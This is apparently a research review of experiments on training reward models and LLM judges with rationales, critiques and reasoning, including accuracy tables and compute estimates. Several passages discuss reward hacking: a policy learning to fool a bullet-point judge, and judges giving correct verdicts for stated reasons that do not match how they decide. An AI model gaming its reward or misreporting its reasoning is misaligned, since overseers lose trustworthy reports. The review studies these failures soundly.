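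The fixed sentence does less damage than a borrowed critique because it has no false details about the problem. But it labels every answer from the student wrong, even the right ones. Unlike a real critique, it never changes, so the student can't use it to learn which answers need correcting. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues print an example critique that works through a chemistry calculation and ends by declaring it wrong. Relevant critiques may therefore beat the fixed sentence partly because they contain a correct verdict. They are also far longer, so the student did more computation during training, though not during testing.

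Kapusuzoglu and colleagues conclude that irrelevant critiques mislead the student. If a model can learn to ignore critiques, it should eventually do no worse with the borrowed ones than with the fixed sentence. But at the batch size of their main experiments, one pass over 10,000 problems takes only about 156 steps, and a model that has already learned to follow feedback may need more than that to learn to ignore useless feedback.

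It is also unclear whether borrowed critiques are worse than none. In their main experiments, which used 100,000 problems, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues also trained a version without critiques and reported a relative drop of 114% on AMC23. A score can't fall by more than 100%, so the figure must be the full method's lead as a percentage of the lower score. The full method scored 37.5%, which implies 17.5% without critiques. That is slightly below the 18.3% borrowed critiques reached with a tenth of the data. The two runs are too different to compare directly, but they give no reason to think borrowed critiques are worse than none.

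The same experiments included a competing method, Critique Fine-Tuning, in which the student learns to write the critique itself. A version trained on GPT-4o's critiques scored 55.6% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, compared with 76.9% for the base model and 76.1% for the student that only read critiques. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues also print examples of a model trained to write critiques ending its answers to ordinary true-or-false questions with "Conclusion: right", as if it were grading someone else's work.

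Those critiques were about the right problems, yet the model carried the habit of writing critiques into its answers. This makes it more plausible that RDPO's shuffled rationales could have spoiled nearly every answer. RDPO's ordinary rationales evidently don't cause the same trouble, since the model trained on them beat DPO. RDPO also applies a DPO loss to the answers, while Critique Fine-Tuning has nothing comparable.

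### Unrelated text that still helps

In self-distillation, one model plays both student and teacher. The student sees only the problem, while the teacher also sees extra text, such as a reference solution. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. *Shuffled OPSD* (2026) found that this can work even when the reference belongs to a different problem. Training with an unrelated reference and a problem with its words shuffled gave better results on normal problems than the standard method, which uses the correct reference and the intact problem.

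Part of that improvement came from scrambling the problem, which helped even when the unrelated reference stayed the same. Scrambling the reference as well removed some of the benefit, so the teacher was still using the reference's structure. These results show that mismatched text doesn't always hurt, at least when a model only reads it. They don't show that fitting text has no value, because the stronger method changed both the problem and the reference.

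A closer fit did help in another self-distillation experiment. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) gave the teacher either the reference solution or a critique that followed the student's reasoning step by step. Accuracy was 5.27 points higher with the critique. Both texts were about the right problem, so relevance alone doesn't explain the difference. Kara and Ersoy found that the critique changed the teacher's probabilities only where the student's reasoning went wrong. Such a critique gives the student a reason to change one step and leave the rest alone, which neither a correct solution nor a borrowed critique can do.

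When a model improves its answer after reading a critique, the critique may not be the cause. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses critiques from a weaker model to train a stronger one, and first checks whether the stronger model can reach a correct answer after reading each critique. That check alone may keep vague or irrelevant critiques, because the model might have corrected itself anyway. The method therefore also requires each critique to be relevant and useful.

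Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, used a gentler control than shuffling. They gave models questions about cause and effect, and when a model answered wrongly, they asked it to try again. In one condition the model read a critique of its causal reasoning, for instance that it had overlooked a common cause. In another it read a critique of the same length and framing without any causal vocabulary. In the last it was asked only whether it was sure. These are the shares of wrong answers that the models corrected:

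| Prompt before the second attempt | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal critique | 58.7% | 69.9% |
| Critique without causal vocabulary | 52.8% | 74.5% |
| "Are you sure?" | 5.2% | 52.6% |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the causal critique corrected 53.5 points more than the bare question did, and the matched critique corrected 47.6 points more. For GPT-5.2, the matched critique did slightly better than the causal one, though the difference could be due to chance. If Chang and Geng had compared the causal critique only with the bare question, they would have credited causal reasoning with far more than it contributed.

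Extra computation did not necessarily produce the rest, because the matched critique was still coherent text that cast doubt on the model's answer, and models often change an answer when told it's wrong. In a separate test on GPT-4 Turbo, Chang and Geng left out any statement that the answer was wrong. Causal critiques then corrected 55.9% of the answers and non-causal ones 34.5%, so the causal content made a bigger difference without that statement.

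### How rarely preference studies run this test

A short search found only one preference or reward-model study that used shuffled or irrelevant rationales, the experiment by Just and colleagues. Others may exist, but the test is uncommon. Recent studies more often remove the rationales. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, trains reward models with and without a loss on the reasons behind each preference, and with and without a regularization term. None of the four combinations uses reasons taken from other preferences.

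*R3* (2025) reports a similar test on a 14-billion-parameter generative reward model. The model scored 83.5% on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, when trained on the full data, and 71.2% when trained without the reasoning traces. Removing the traces avoids the damage that false or irrelevant text can do, so this test better estimates how useful the traces are to a developer. But it removes the reasons, the tokens to predict and the written steps before the verdict together, so the 12-point drop could come from any of them.

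## Does reasoning need to be taught with explanations?

A reward model can learn to reason before giving its verdict even if its training data contains no explanations of preferences. Developers let it write freely and reward it only when its verdict matches the label. If it then judges as well as a model trained on written rationales, accurate judging doesn't require training on them.

### Learning to reason from labels alone

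Most recent work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. With the kidney pair, one round of training has four steps:

1. The reward model reads the question and both answers and writes several judgments, say eight. Random sampling makes them differ. Each contains some reasoning and ends with a verdict, "A" or "B".
2. A fixed rule compares each verdict with the label and gives a reward $R_i$ of 1 for a match and 0 (or −1) otherwise.
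3. The algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group. It subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which gives the advantage $A_i = (R_i - \bar{R})/\sigma_R$.
4. Training raises the probability of every token in the judgments with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. A cap on each update and a penalty for moving away from the starting model keep the changes small.

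If six of the eight verdicts are right, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct verdict then has an advantage of 0.58, and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair.

This procedure doesn't check the reasoning. A judgment in favor of the short kidney answer gets 0.58 whether the reason given is that the answer is direct or that it came first. The label still carries at most one bit, so it can't specify what the annotator cared about. It can only select among lines of reasoning that the model already sometimes writes.

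### How much the written rationales added

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, measured what explanations add to this kind of training. In their full method, a stronger model such as OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes reasoning that justifies the labeled choice. The reward model learns to reproduce about 8,700 of these texts, then trains on labels by reinforcement learning. It is prompted to classify each question as chat or reasoning, to write its own grading criteria for chat, and to solve reasoning problems itself before judging.

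They added these parts one at a time to Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, and measured accuracy on RewardBench:

| Version | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.8% | 74.3% | 86.8% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on labels | 92.5% | 81.5% | 89.7% | 94.4% | 89.5% |
| With instructions to write criteria | 93.0% | 82.5% | 90.8% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
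| With sorting of questions as well | 92.3% | 82.6% | 91.6% | 96.3% | 90.8% |
| With distilled reasoning first (full method) | 95.3% | 83.1% | 91.9% | 95.2% | 91.4% |

Reinforcement learning on labels supplied 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained, the instructions 1.3 and the written rationales 0.6. The reasoning score fell by 1.1 points when Chen and colleagues added distillation, although they conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient and that distillation helps in every category. Distillation mainly restored the ordinary chat score, which reinforcement learning had lowered.

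Distillation looks weaker than it is because it was the last step. Distillation alone brought the average to 89.0%, nearly as high as reinforcement learning alone, so the two are largely substitutes on this benchmark. Distillation may also make training more reliable. In a 14-billion-parameter version that skipped it, the reward dropped sharply near the end of training.

A second set of experiments included models that learned to write only the verdict, with no reasoning at all:

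| Training of the 32B model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only, all data | 90.9% | 75.4% | 65.9% |
| Rationales, then verdicts only, all data | 91.2% | 76.7% | 65.4% |
| Rationales, then reinforcement learning, all data | 91.4% | 79.1% | 73.0% |
| Verdicts only, 9,000 pairs | 88.8% | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Rationales, 9,000 pairs | 89.0% | 76.3% | 72.0% |

On RewardBench, the model without any reasoning scored 90.9%, about the same as the 90.8% that reinforcement learning reached without rationales. RewardBench is therefore a poor test of whether reasoning helps, taught or not. On RMB, another set of preference pairs, the gap between the full method and verdicts alone is 7 points. But the step-by-step ablation was run only on RewardBench, so it doesn't show how much of that gap depends on written rationales.

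The model in the second row of the table was trained on rationales and then trained to answer without reasoning, so it shows how much learning from rationales helps when the model doesn't write them. Its average over the three benchmarks was only 0.4 points above that of the model that never saw a rationale. By contrast, the model that kept writing its reasoning reached 72.0% on RMB with 9,000 pairs. The rationales therefore helped mainly by teaching the model to write something useful before its verdict. Unlike in RDPO, little of the benefit remained when the model answered without reasoning, although the later training on verdicts may have erased some of what the rationales had taught.

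Chen and colleagues also trained a family of models on labels with no preference rationales. These started from Qwen models that had learned general reasoning from about 800,000 examples produced by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Here are both families' averages over the three benchmarks:

| Size | Preference rationales, then labels | General reasoning, then labels |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 73.9% | 69.2% |
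| 14B | 77.8% | 79.6% |
| 32B | 81.2% | 81.5% |

At the two larger sizes, the models did at least as well without training on preference rationales. The averages were equal at 32B, but the model trained with rationales scored 3.2 points higher on RMB and 4.8 points lower on RM-Bench. Both models were taught to reason, so the comparison shows only that a large amount of general reasoning training can replace a small number of preference explanations.

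### Which judgments benefit

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) has a cleaner control for the value of reasoning learned from labels. Its models also started from Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained by reinforcement learning on labels, with a reward of 1 or −1 and no written rationales. The training data for the project came to about 420,000 pairs, many with labels from GPT-4o or from a program that checked answers. A second set of models, called DirectJudge, had the same starting points and data but gave the verdict immediately. Their RewardBench scores were:

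| Category | 7B, immediate | 7B, reasoning | 32B, immediate | 32B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.0% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 94.7% |
| Hard chat | 69.7% | 70.4% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| Safety | 85.5% | 80.7% | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| Reasoning | 79.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| Average | 80.2% | 82.2% | 90.4% | 91.2% |

All of the average gain comes from the mathematics and code in the reasoning category. There, writing out the reasoning added 10.5 points to the smaller model and 7.4 to the larger one. Across the other three categories, it lowered the average by about one point at both sizes. The depth account predicts this pattern, because checking a calculation takes many dependent steps, unlike choosing the friendlier of two replies. But reasoning also added 2 to 3 points on PandaLM, a test of more subjective human preferences, so the benefit isn't confined to mathematics and code.

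Neither version learned from explanations, so these gains cannot come from supervised rationales. They could still depend on the content of the reasoning, since a judge that works out the correct answer to a problem has written something true and relevant. The control shows only that the model can produce such content without training on explanations of preferences.

### Explanations against working

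A polished explanation also differs from the reasoning that leads to a verdict. In *Think-RM*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 pairs from the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset. One version learned from the annotators' written justifications for their choices. The other two learned from the output of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model that judged each pair ten times. The first of these learned from the explanation QwQ gave after it had finished thinking. The second learned from the thinking itself, using the longest trace that led to the labeled verdict. Hong and colleagues then trained this last version further on labels by reinforcement learning.

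| Training text | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Tokens per RM-Bench judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human explanations | 81.0% | 72.0% | 80.8% | 67.8% | 102 |
| QwQ's explanations | 76.1% | 72.0% | 78.3% | 67.5% | 401 |
| QwQ's thinking | 74.9% | 71.5% | 85.4% | 75.2% | 3,229 |
| QwQ's thinking, then labels | 81.5% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 75.1% | 1,799 |

Human explanations beat QwQ's by 5 points on HelpSteer2, where the test pairs came from the same source as the training pairs, but were no better on HelpSteer3, a later and harder dataset. This would be expected if the annotators' reasons carried information about those particular annotators' preferences, which QwQ could only infer. But reinforcement learning on labels closed the gap without using the annotators' reasons. The final model led by 0.6 points, or about two test pairs out of 352, a total inferred from the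 percentages. In a version of the task with graded preferences, human explanations stayed 1.4 points ahead on HelpSteer2.

The choice of pairs may have favored QwQ. Hong and colleagues dropped every pair on which all ten of QwQ's verdicts disagreed with the label. Those preferences were the hardest for QwQ to predict, so a human explanation would probably have taught the model most about them.

Training on QwQ's thinking improved the model's RM-Bench score far more than training on QwQ's explanations of the same pairs. Judges trained on the thinking wrote about eight times as much, so the extra computation could account for the difference. The number of tokens cannot be the whole cause, because taking a majority vote over 16 short judgments used even more tokens and gained only about one point. The reasoning was also supervised, since the model imitated thousands of QwQ's traces, chosen for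 length and a correct verdict, before it learned from labels alone.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

All of these results measure how often a judge's verdict is correct. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, object that a judge can choose the right response for a reason that will fail elsewhere. In their example, a user froze during a presentation. Response A is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, while response B recommends exposure therapy. A judge that prefers A for its bullet points gives the correct verdict for a bad reason.

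To measure how often this happens, they first need a reference for the right reason. Google's Gemini 3 Pro writes one for each pair, either by combining several human reviews or, where the dataset has only labels, by justifying the labeled choice. Gemini then acts as a checker. It picks out the decisive points in the reference, looks for them in the judge's reasoning, and accepts or rejects that reasoning. Spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts whose reasoning it rejects:

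$$\text{S-Corr} = \frac{\text{correct verdicts with rejected reasoning}}{\text{all correct verdicts}}.$$

If a judge is right on 75 of 100 pairs and Gemini rejects its reasoning on 30 of those, its spurious correctness is 40%.

In these results, the first number in each cell is accuracy and the second is spurious correctness:

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
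| RRM-32B (from *Reward Reasoning Model*) | 74.7% / 59.0% | 88.5% / 36.7% | 65.1% / 62.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, no further training | 74.1% / 40.0% | 87.9% / 20.1% | 65.2% / 36.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on labels | 75.5% / 46.9% | 88.1% / 29.0% | 65.7% / 45.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained with R-Align | 76.3% / 29.2% | 92.0% / 14.6% | 65.7% / 26.9% |

RRM-32B and the untrained Qwen3-14B are almost equally accurate, but RRM-32B has far more spurious correctness. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with each as the reward model, under the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs. Qwen3-8B improved on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following when Qwen3-14B was the reward model, but its average score on those tests collapsed when RRM-32B was.

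The two judges differ in size, origin and training as well as in their stated reasons, so any of these differences could explain the result. Other experiments found RRM-32B useful. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, a responding model trained on RRM-32B's verdicts improved steadily on two tests of science and general knowledge. Another, trained by DPO on RRM-32B's preference labels, scored 55.4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark, against 51.9 with labels from GPT-4o. The results may disagree because DPO used a fixed set of responses, so the model could not search for ones that fooled the judge. The other run used reinforcement learning, but with questions whose answers are easier to check than most.

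The measure also depends heavily on Gemini. Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest spurious correctness of all the judges, at 2% to 6%, which is unsurprising because it checks its own reasons against references it wrote. For two of the three datasets, those references are guesses based on the pair and the label, like RDPO's rationales. A judge could therefore score badly for giving the annotator's real reason if the reference gives a different one. Lai and colleagues did, however, compare the checker's decisions with those of human annotators.

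The training results are stronger evidence because the judges shared a starting model and preference data. Training on labels made Qwen3-14B slightly more accurate but made its reasons worse, with spurious correctness rising by 7 to 9 points. An 8-billion-parameter version gained up to 6.5 points of accuracy, while its reasons hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on labels can evidently improve verdicts without improving the reasoning meant to support them.

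R-Align gives a judgment a reward of 1 only if its verdict is correct and the checker accepts its reasoning. Compared with training on labels, this lowered spurious correctness by 14 to 19 points in the larger model and 4 to 13 in the smaller one. Accuracy rose much less, by an average of 1.6 points in the larger model and 0.2 in the smaller. Lai and colleagues still report that responding models trained using these judges improved consistently on science, code, instruction following and general tasks.

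Their measurements also show a difference between the two RM-R1 families at 32B. Average accuracy was nearly equal, but the family taught with preference rationales had less spurious correctness on all three datasets (33% against 51% on HelpSteer3, for example). Written explanations may therefore have improved the models' reasons without raising average accuracy, the score reported in the original comparison. But o3 and Claude wrote those explanations for a known label, as Gemini did for many of the references, so part of the gap could come from a shared way of justifying choices.

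### Rewarding agreement with human critiques

Human critiques avoid some of this circularity, because the people who chose a response can also explain their choice. Wang and colleagues used human critiques in training in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the paper that found the high rates of flawed critiques described earlier. Their reward is 0 for a wrong verdict and $1 + \lambda R_{\text{process}}$ for a right one, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the reasons. $R_{\text{process}}$ is 1 if the main arguments in the model's critique overlap enough with those in the human critique, and 0 otherwise.

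Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to measure the overlap. Its decisions matched human ones 86% of the time in a check on 49 examples, so the added reward is noisy. Only HelpSteer3 had human critiques, so they trained a second model on it to predict the reward for the rest of their 164,000 pairs. When they instead used only labels for those remaining pairs, the judge did worse than one trained on labels throughout.

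With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the critique reward improved accuracy on all seven benchmarks, including by 0.4 points on LitBench (creative writing), 2.6 on HelpSteer3 and 3.2 on RewardBench 2. The paper reports an average of 64.8% with the critique reward and 61.6% without it. But the seven scores with the critique reward average 63.4%, so the average gain is 1.9 points, not 3.2.

The effect on a responding model was much larger. Wang and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps, one with each judge, and compared their answers on Arena-Hard. Averaged over four judging models, the copy trained with the critique-based judge won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%, although its answers were shorter. Each judge also picked the best of several candidate programs for a coding test. As the number of candidates rose from two to eight, the share of correct picks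 rose from 77.0% to 86.0% with the critique-based judge but fell from 76.3% to 75.0% with the label-only judge, below the 77.1% of a model with no judge.

Both judges were trained on the same pairs with the same settings, but they used different amounts of computation. Comparing critiques and training the second model raised the time per training step from 156 to 196 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter judge, and from 655 to 766 seconds for a larger one. Those are the times if some of the work runs in parallel. If it runs in sequence, the times rise to 289 and 874 seconds, which better reflect the amount of extra work.

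*EnGRICH* repeated the comparison with other models and found no such advantage. It used 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000 had human critiques. These are average accuracies over seven benchmarks, six of them the same as in the earlier study:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

The rerun used different starting models and less data, and researchers may tune a rival method less carefully than their own. Still, a gain that disappears under these changes is not a dependable effect of human explanations.

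EnGRICH's own method uses the critiques in more detail. One component writes a list of points that a good critique of the pair should cover, and another marks each point as matched, missing or misstated. With $m$ matched, $u$ missing and $e$ misstated, the score is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}.$$

For the kidney pair, the points might be that the first answer is direct, that the second adds unrequested detail, and that the first names no hormone. A critique that covers one, omits one and gets one wrong scores 0.4. This score is added to the reward for a correct verdict. If every judgment in a group is wrong, the model also revises one of them, using the list of points as a guide but without seeing the label.

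The gain over the label-only judge was about 3 points for both models, and it appeared on all seven benchmarks. On Qwen3-4B it ranged from 1.3 points on RM-Bench to 6.4 on HREF, a test of instruction following. The trained judges wrote critiques about as long as those from the other methods, so extra tokens before the verdict don't explain the difference. EnGRICH used the same preference pairs and number of passes as the label-only judge, but it took more computation because it ran the additional components during training. Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger model, had also prepared those components' initial training data.

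An ablation raises doubts about how much the human critiques contributed. Gemma3-12B averaged 67.4% when trained on labels alone, and 66.7% when the point-writing component learned only from human critiques and then stayed fixed. It also averaged 67.4% when the points affected the judge's reward only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques. The full gain appeared only when the component kept training on all the pairs, including those where its only training signal was whether its points ranked correct judgments above wrong ones. Human critiques still helped, since results improved as their number increased from zero to 12,000, but they served as a starting point that training on labels had to refine.

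### From better reasons to better models

A benchmark tests a judge on a fixed set of responses, whereas a model in training learns to produce responses that the judge rewards. Suppose that exactly one response in each benchmark pair has bullet points, and that it is the better one in 75% of pairs. A judge that looks only for bullet points scores 75%, the same as one that reads the content and errs a quarter of the time. But a model trained with the bullet-point judge learns to use bullet points everywhere. Once every response has them, that judge can only guess, while the one that reads the content can still tell good content from bad.

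The gap between two judges' benchmark accuracy can therefore overstate or understate the difference between the models trained with them. The judge trained on QwQ's thinking led the one trained on human explanations by 7 points on RM-Bench, but the models that Hong and colleagues trained with them had almost identical length-controlled win rates, 31.6% and 31.9%. They attribute this to easy training prompts, on which the two judges were about equally accurate. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, two judges differed by only 1.9 points, but one of the models trained with them led the other by 13 points. Supervised explanations are largely unnecessary for matching labels on a benchmark, at least for larger models that have already learned to reason, but they look more valuable when the judge has to guide training.

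*EnGRICH* found a smaller benefit there. On three tests, the responding model trained with its judge scored 2 to 3 points higher than the one trained with the label-only judge. The label-only judge's model didn't collapse, though, and it improved on two of the tests and lost about one point on the third.

This evidence doesn't establish that sound reasons cause the improvement. The contrast between RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B is only a correlation, and the two judges differ in many other ways. Training the same judge with and without a reward for its reasons does test causation, and it shows that the whole procedure can help. But that procedure also gives the judge knowledge from the stronger model that checks the reasons or prepares the references, and it uses more computation.

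A critique score can also provide a learning signal where labels provide none. When all eight verdicts on a pair are correct, a reward based only on labels gives every judgment an advantage of zero, while a critique score still separates them. An arbitrary bonus would also break those ties, but it wouldn't necessarily help. In *JudgeLRM*, a bonus for longer reasoning lowered agreement with human annotators.

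A judge may not base its verdicts on the reasons it writes. A responding model in training receives only the verdicts, or scores derived from them. If a judge mentions bullet points but actually responds to sympathy, its poor explanation therefore does not harm the responding model. Similarly, if R-Align taught a judge to explain its verdicts better without changing how it reached them, the responding model would not benefit. The small changes in benchmark accuracy are compatible with this possibility, but the reported gains in the trained models make it less likely that R-Align improved only the explanations.

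The judge may also have learned something quite general. Wang and colleagues found that their critique-based judge used words such as "unusable" and "incorrect" more often, while the label-only judge relied on "comprehensive" and "clear". A habit of looking for serious faults could improve many judgments without the model learning the particular reason behind any of them. The ablations in both studies of human critiques remove the critique reward, but none rewards agreement with a critique of a different pair, so they cannot show whether each critique had to match its own pair.

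## Comparisons at equal compute

Rationales increase the compute needed to process each preference pair. When two methods train on the same number of pairs, the one with rationales uses more compute, and part of its gain could come from that. A fair comparison would use the same number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) for both methods. Without rationales, the extra operations could go to more pairs, a larger model or several votes.

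### The cost of a token

A model with $N$ parameters uses about $2N$ FLOP to process one token, because it multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum. Training takes about $6N$ FLOP per token, which includes the same $2N$ plus about $4N$ to work backward through the layers and find how each parameter should change. These estimates leave out attention, which takes more compute as the text gets longer but adds little at a few hundred tokens.

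Reading or writing a token uses $2N$ FLOP, but writing is slower, so two methods with equal FLOP can take very different amounts of time.

### What RDPO costs

Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens, each response has 300 and the rationale has 100. DPO runs the prompt with each response through the model being trained, which takes 1,000 tokens, and then runs the same 1,000 tokens through the frozen reference model. RDPO adds a 900-token pass over the prompt, both responses and the rationale.

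| Step, for one pair | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the prompt with each response | 1,000 | $6{,}000N$ |
| Reference model | 1,000 | $2{,}000N$ |
| **DPO** | | $8{,}000N$ |
| Training on the rationale | 900 | $5{,}400N$ |
| **RDPO** | | $13{,}400N$ |
| Writing the rationale beforehand | 900 | $1{,}800N$ |

On these assumptions, 3,000 RDPO pairs require about 40 million $N$ of compute, and the 9,000 DPO pairs that gave the same win rate require 72 million $N$. The threefold reduction in data is therefore a 1.8-fold reduction in compute, or 1.6-fold if the base model also has to write the rationales. If the supervised pass before both methods covered all 12,000 pairs, it added 36 million $N$ to each total, which lowers the reduction to 1.4-fold, or 1.3-fold if the base model writes the rationales.

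At equal numbers of pairs, RDPO uses about 1.7 times as much compute as DPO. With the compute RDPO uses on 12,000 pairs, DPO could train on about 20,000. The extra pairs probably would not have closed the gap, because DPO's win rate had already levelled off. RDPO trained on 1,000 pairs also led against DPO trained on 11,000. RDPO had then used 13 million $N$ of compute to DPO's 88 million $N$, not counting the supervised pass, so a larger compute budget can't explain that lead.

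Most of the added compute comes from processing the pair again. The 100 tokens of rationale account for only $600N$ of the $5{,}400N$, so a one-sentence rationale would take nearly as much compute as a detailed one. Shuffling the rationales doesn't change the compute, so comparing original and shuffled rationales is an equal-compute test. The shuffled model performed much worse, though mostly because the wrong rationales did harm.

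The RDPO experiments don't include DPO with a supervised loss on the chosen response as a baseline. This baseline would use much less compute than RDPO, because DPO already computes the log-probability of the chosen response and the added loss requires almost no extra computation. With the same compute as RDPO, it could train on about 1.7 times as many pairs.

Using less data may matter more to a developer than using less compute. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia H100 chip at 40% of its peak speed would take about 12 minutes for the 3,000 RDPO pairs and 21 minutes for the 9,000 DPO pairs. If people label one pair a minute, labeling the 6,000 additional DPO pairs would take 100 hours.

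### A critic at every judgment

The compute comparison changes when a large critic writes critiques for a small reward model. Ye and colleagues found that 5,000 pairs with critiques from the 103-billion-parameter Command R+ were equivalent to about 90,000 ordinary pairs. For a 7-billion-parameter reward model, with the text lengths above and 100-token critiques, training on an ordinary pair takes 42 trillion FLOP, while a pair with critiques takes about 300 trillion, mostly for the critic. The critiques therefore reduce the number of pairs needed 18-fold but reduce training compute only 2.5-fold.

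Using the critic at test time as well raises the compute per score from 7 trillion FLOP to about 132 trillion. After about 18,000 responses, the extra compute equals what the method saved in training. A reinforcement learning run that scores 1,000 responses per step would reach that point in 18 steps.

### Judges with and without thinking

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measured both accuracy and FLOP for Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. These models can reason at length before answering, and this "thinking" mode can be turned on or off without changing the weights. The study tested the models as judges on RewardBench without further training, with each pair shown in both orders.

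They also tried cheaper ways to help the judge without thinking. They put solved examples in the prompt, supplied a rubric (a list of criteria for that kind of question), added a reference answer from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or combined three judgments into one. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged equally over RewardBench's four categories:

| Version of the judge | Accuracy | Compute relative to the first row |
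|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 79.1% | 1.00 |
| Three judgments combined | 80.0% | 3.00 |
| Seven solved examples | 83.6% | 8.16 |
| Rubric | 84.0% | 1.28 |
| Reference answer | 85.3% | 1.42 |
| Thinking | 89.7% | 1.82 |

The three combined judgments are the closest thing here to a control for compute. They used more FLOP than thinking but gained 0.9 points, compared with 10.5 for thinking. In the reasoning category, the judge without thinking was right 77% of the time. A majority of three would have been right 87% of the time if errors were independent across attempts, but it was right 78% of the time, so the judge mostly repeated its mistakes. Hong and colleagues' vote over 16 short judgments similarly gained about one point.

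So adding FLOP alone does not produce the gain. Each vote starts again from the pair and can't build on earlier votes. This suggests that sequential computation helps more than parallel computation, although the written steps may also help because they contain correct reasons.

Information can help substantially with little added computation. The rubric and the reference answer produced about half of thinking's gain with 28% and 42% more compute, respectively. On safety questions, the rubric did better than thinking (95.3% against 87.7%). It describes a good refusal, for example as one that is brief and doesn't repeat harmful content, and a judge may not be able to work out such a policy by reasoning for longer. The seven solved examples added far more tokens than the rubric or the reference answer but helped less.

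However, those two aids take more to produce than the FLOP figures show. The figures leave out the compute Claude used to write the reference answers, and Jayarao and colleagues prepared a separate rubric for each part of the benchmark, a resource that a judge in ordinary use would not have.

The judge also wrote some text with thinking turned off. On the 4-billion-parameter model, this output took 18% to 30% as much compute as the input, and thinking increased the output about four- to sevenfold. The experiment therefore compares short answers with long reasoning. Qwen3's developers had also trained it to reason in thinking mode, so the mode adds a learned skill as well as tokens. The paper reports the same input compute for all three model sizes, which can't be right, since a larger model does more work per token. The ratios within each size are still usable if the same error affects input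 and output.

### One critique or many

Work from 2024 had already separated the benefit of writing a single critique from the benefit of averaging over many. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, trained reward models that write a critique of one response and then feed it to a scoring head, which outputs a number. Training has three stages:

1. The model learns to imitate critiques from Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a much larger model.
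2. It writes its own critiques of the same responses, and these replace the larger model's.
3. It trains the scoring head on its own critiques, while continuing to practice writing them.

Writing a critique before scoring raised average RewardBench accuracy by 4.65 points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 at 70 billion, compared with scalar reward models built on the same base models. Averaging the scores from several critiques added at most 0.70 points at the smaller size and 0.49 at the larger, on reasoning questions, so nearly all the benefit came from the first critique.

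Both kinds of model learned from the same pairs but used different amounts of compute. With the lengths assumed above and one pass per stage, the three stages used about 2.8 times as much compute per pair as training a scalar model. Generating the 405-billion-parameter model's critiques took about seven times as much compute as all of the 8-billion-parameter critic's training. But Ankner and colleagues tuned the number of training passes separately for each kind of model, so the scalar models could have used more training if it had helped. The 405-billion-parameter model also labeled the pairs, which may have made its critiques unusually informative about why one response won.

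The difference in FLOP is smaller in use. Scoring a 300-token response to a 200-token prompt takes $1{,}000N$ FLOP without a critique and $1{,}200N$ with a 100-token critique. The 8-billion-parameter model with critiques was also more accurate on chat and safety than the 70-billion-parameter scalar model, even though the larger model needs about seven times as much compute per score by this estimate.

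Another experiment by Ankner and colleagues keeps the compute used about equal by comparing two models that both write critiques before scoring. One was trained to score from its own critiques and the other from the larger model's, but at test time each used its own. When the models chose the best of 16 responses to Arena-Hard prompts, the second model's choices had a lower win rate than the first's, by 3.31 points at 8 billion parameters and 1.56 at 70 billion. The first model had beaten the ordinary scalar model, which writes no critique, by only 1.84 and 0.89 points, so the second did worse than the scalar model at both sizes. The extra computation before the score helped only when the scoring head had been trained on the kind of critiques it received at test time.

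*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) studies a related task, checking whether a solution to a problem is correct. In one example, Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for buying both. The solution mistakenly treats $10 as the price of both together and gets $8 for the bundle. A verifier that outputs only a score gave this solution 0.999 out of 1. A verifier that wrote out its checks calculated the correct price, $16, and rejected the solution.

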